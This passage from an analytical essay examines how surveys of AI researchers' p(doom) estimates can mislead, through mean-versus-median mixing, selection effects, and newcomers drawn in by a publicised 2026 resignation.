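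Some comparisons also mix means with medians. The campaign group PauseAI publishes a list of p(doom) estimates that puts the mean for the 44 safety researchers in Bensinger's survey beside medians of 5 to 10% for machine-learning researchers in 2023. The machine-learning researchers' answers to one question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, so comparing one group's mean with the other's median adds about 11 points to the gap that don't reflect any disagreement.

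Even if calculated correctly, the gap between safety researchers' and other AI experts' estimates of risk would have several causes. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the 2020 survey, notes that the respondents had dedicated their careers to the problem, so we should expect them to be more concerned than AI experts in general. That is selection, but the gap also reflects what they have learned from the work, and that part isn't a bias that departures could hide.

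Sceptics who ignore surveys of machine-learning researchers make the gap look too small, and worried people who leave ordinary AI research for safety work make it look too large. Nobody knows which effect is bigger. The answers of the machine-learning researchers surveyed show that opinions differ, but these researchers can't stand in for the well-informed people in the opening example who weren't selected for being worried.

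### Departures that bring people in

A departure that millions of people read about may also attract newcomers, who are likely to be worried about AI. The offset argument includes only the loss of one pessimist.

If a researcher who puts the risk at 90% leaves a field of 600 whose average estimate is 30%, three newcomers at 50% bring the mean back to where it was. Offsetting twelve such leavers takes 36 newcomers. The technical field has been growing by roughly 100 people a year, and one year's newcomers would raise the mean by almost 3 points if they averaged 50%. Who joins therefore affects the mean much more than a dozen departures do, and a modest rise in newcomers' worry could outweigh those departures.

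Coxon's resignation is the obvious example. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* notes that he appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News, and that lawmakers and celebrities referred to his resignation. According to polling by David Shor that Mowshowitz quotes, the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

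Two months later, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours appealed directly to people who are scared and think superintelligence may be only a year or two away. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez asked them to make a plan that week and apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas. She had previously hesitated to tell people to change careers, especially those already saving lives in other fields. Someone who puts p(doom) at 2% is unlikely to respond to such an appeal.

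The process after that may also favor worried people. Rodriguez says her colleagues find that people who want to move into AI safety reasonably often drop out once they see how much work it takes. Those who persist through months of study and rejected applications presumably include the most worried, although savings and confidence must help too.

Many of the newcomers may never appear in a survey of technical researchers. Rodriguez listed three kinds of work as most urgent, and only one was research, the kind that can produce results quickly. The others were influencing AI companies and influencing policy that can move fast. In the week after Coxon's post, Fournes, who runs PauseAI, told supporters to do nothing for a few days except contact journalists and policymakers, speak out publicly and join protests. If most newcomers follow advice like his, they will raise the average only in surveys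 that include campaigners. Understanding AI said it was unclear where the new interest would go.

It is also hard to say how much of the interest Coxon caused. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had given much the same warning several times since 2023, with far less effect. By September 2026 most Americans already opposed building data centres near their homes, and people who resented the industry were ready to believe the worst of it. Some of the people now applying for safety jobs would probably have applied anyway after the next AI accident.

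Lichtenberg also describes the "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a belief that comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. The repetition adds no evidence for the belief, though the belief may well be true. If many people enter the field because everyone around them seems alarmed, their estimates will raise the field's average p(doom) but will largely repeat one another. A survey that counted them as independent judgements would overstate the support for a high p(doom).

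Public departures can also discourage people from entering safety research, since a worried student who believes Coxon may go into politics instead. It is therefore uncertain whether resignations raise or lower the number of pessimists in alignment research, and newcomers who decided in the autumn of 2026 to join will mostly start work in 2027. Survey organisers could find out by asking respondents what year they entered the field and what their p(doom) was then. People's memories of their past estimates are unreliable, but a large jump in the estimates of those who joined after September 2026 would be easy to see.
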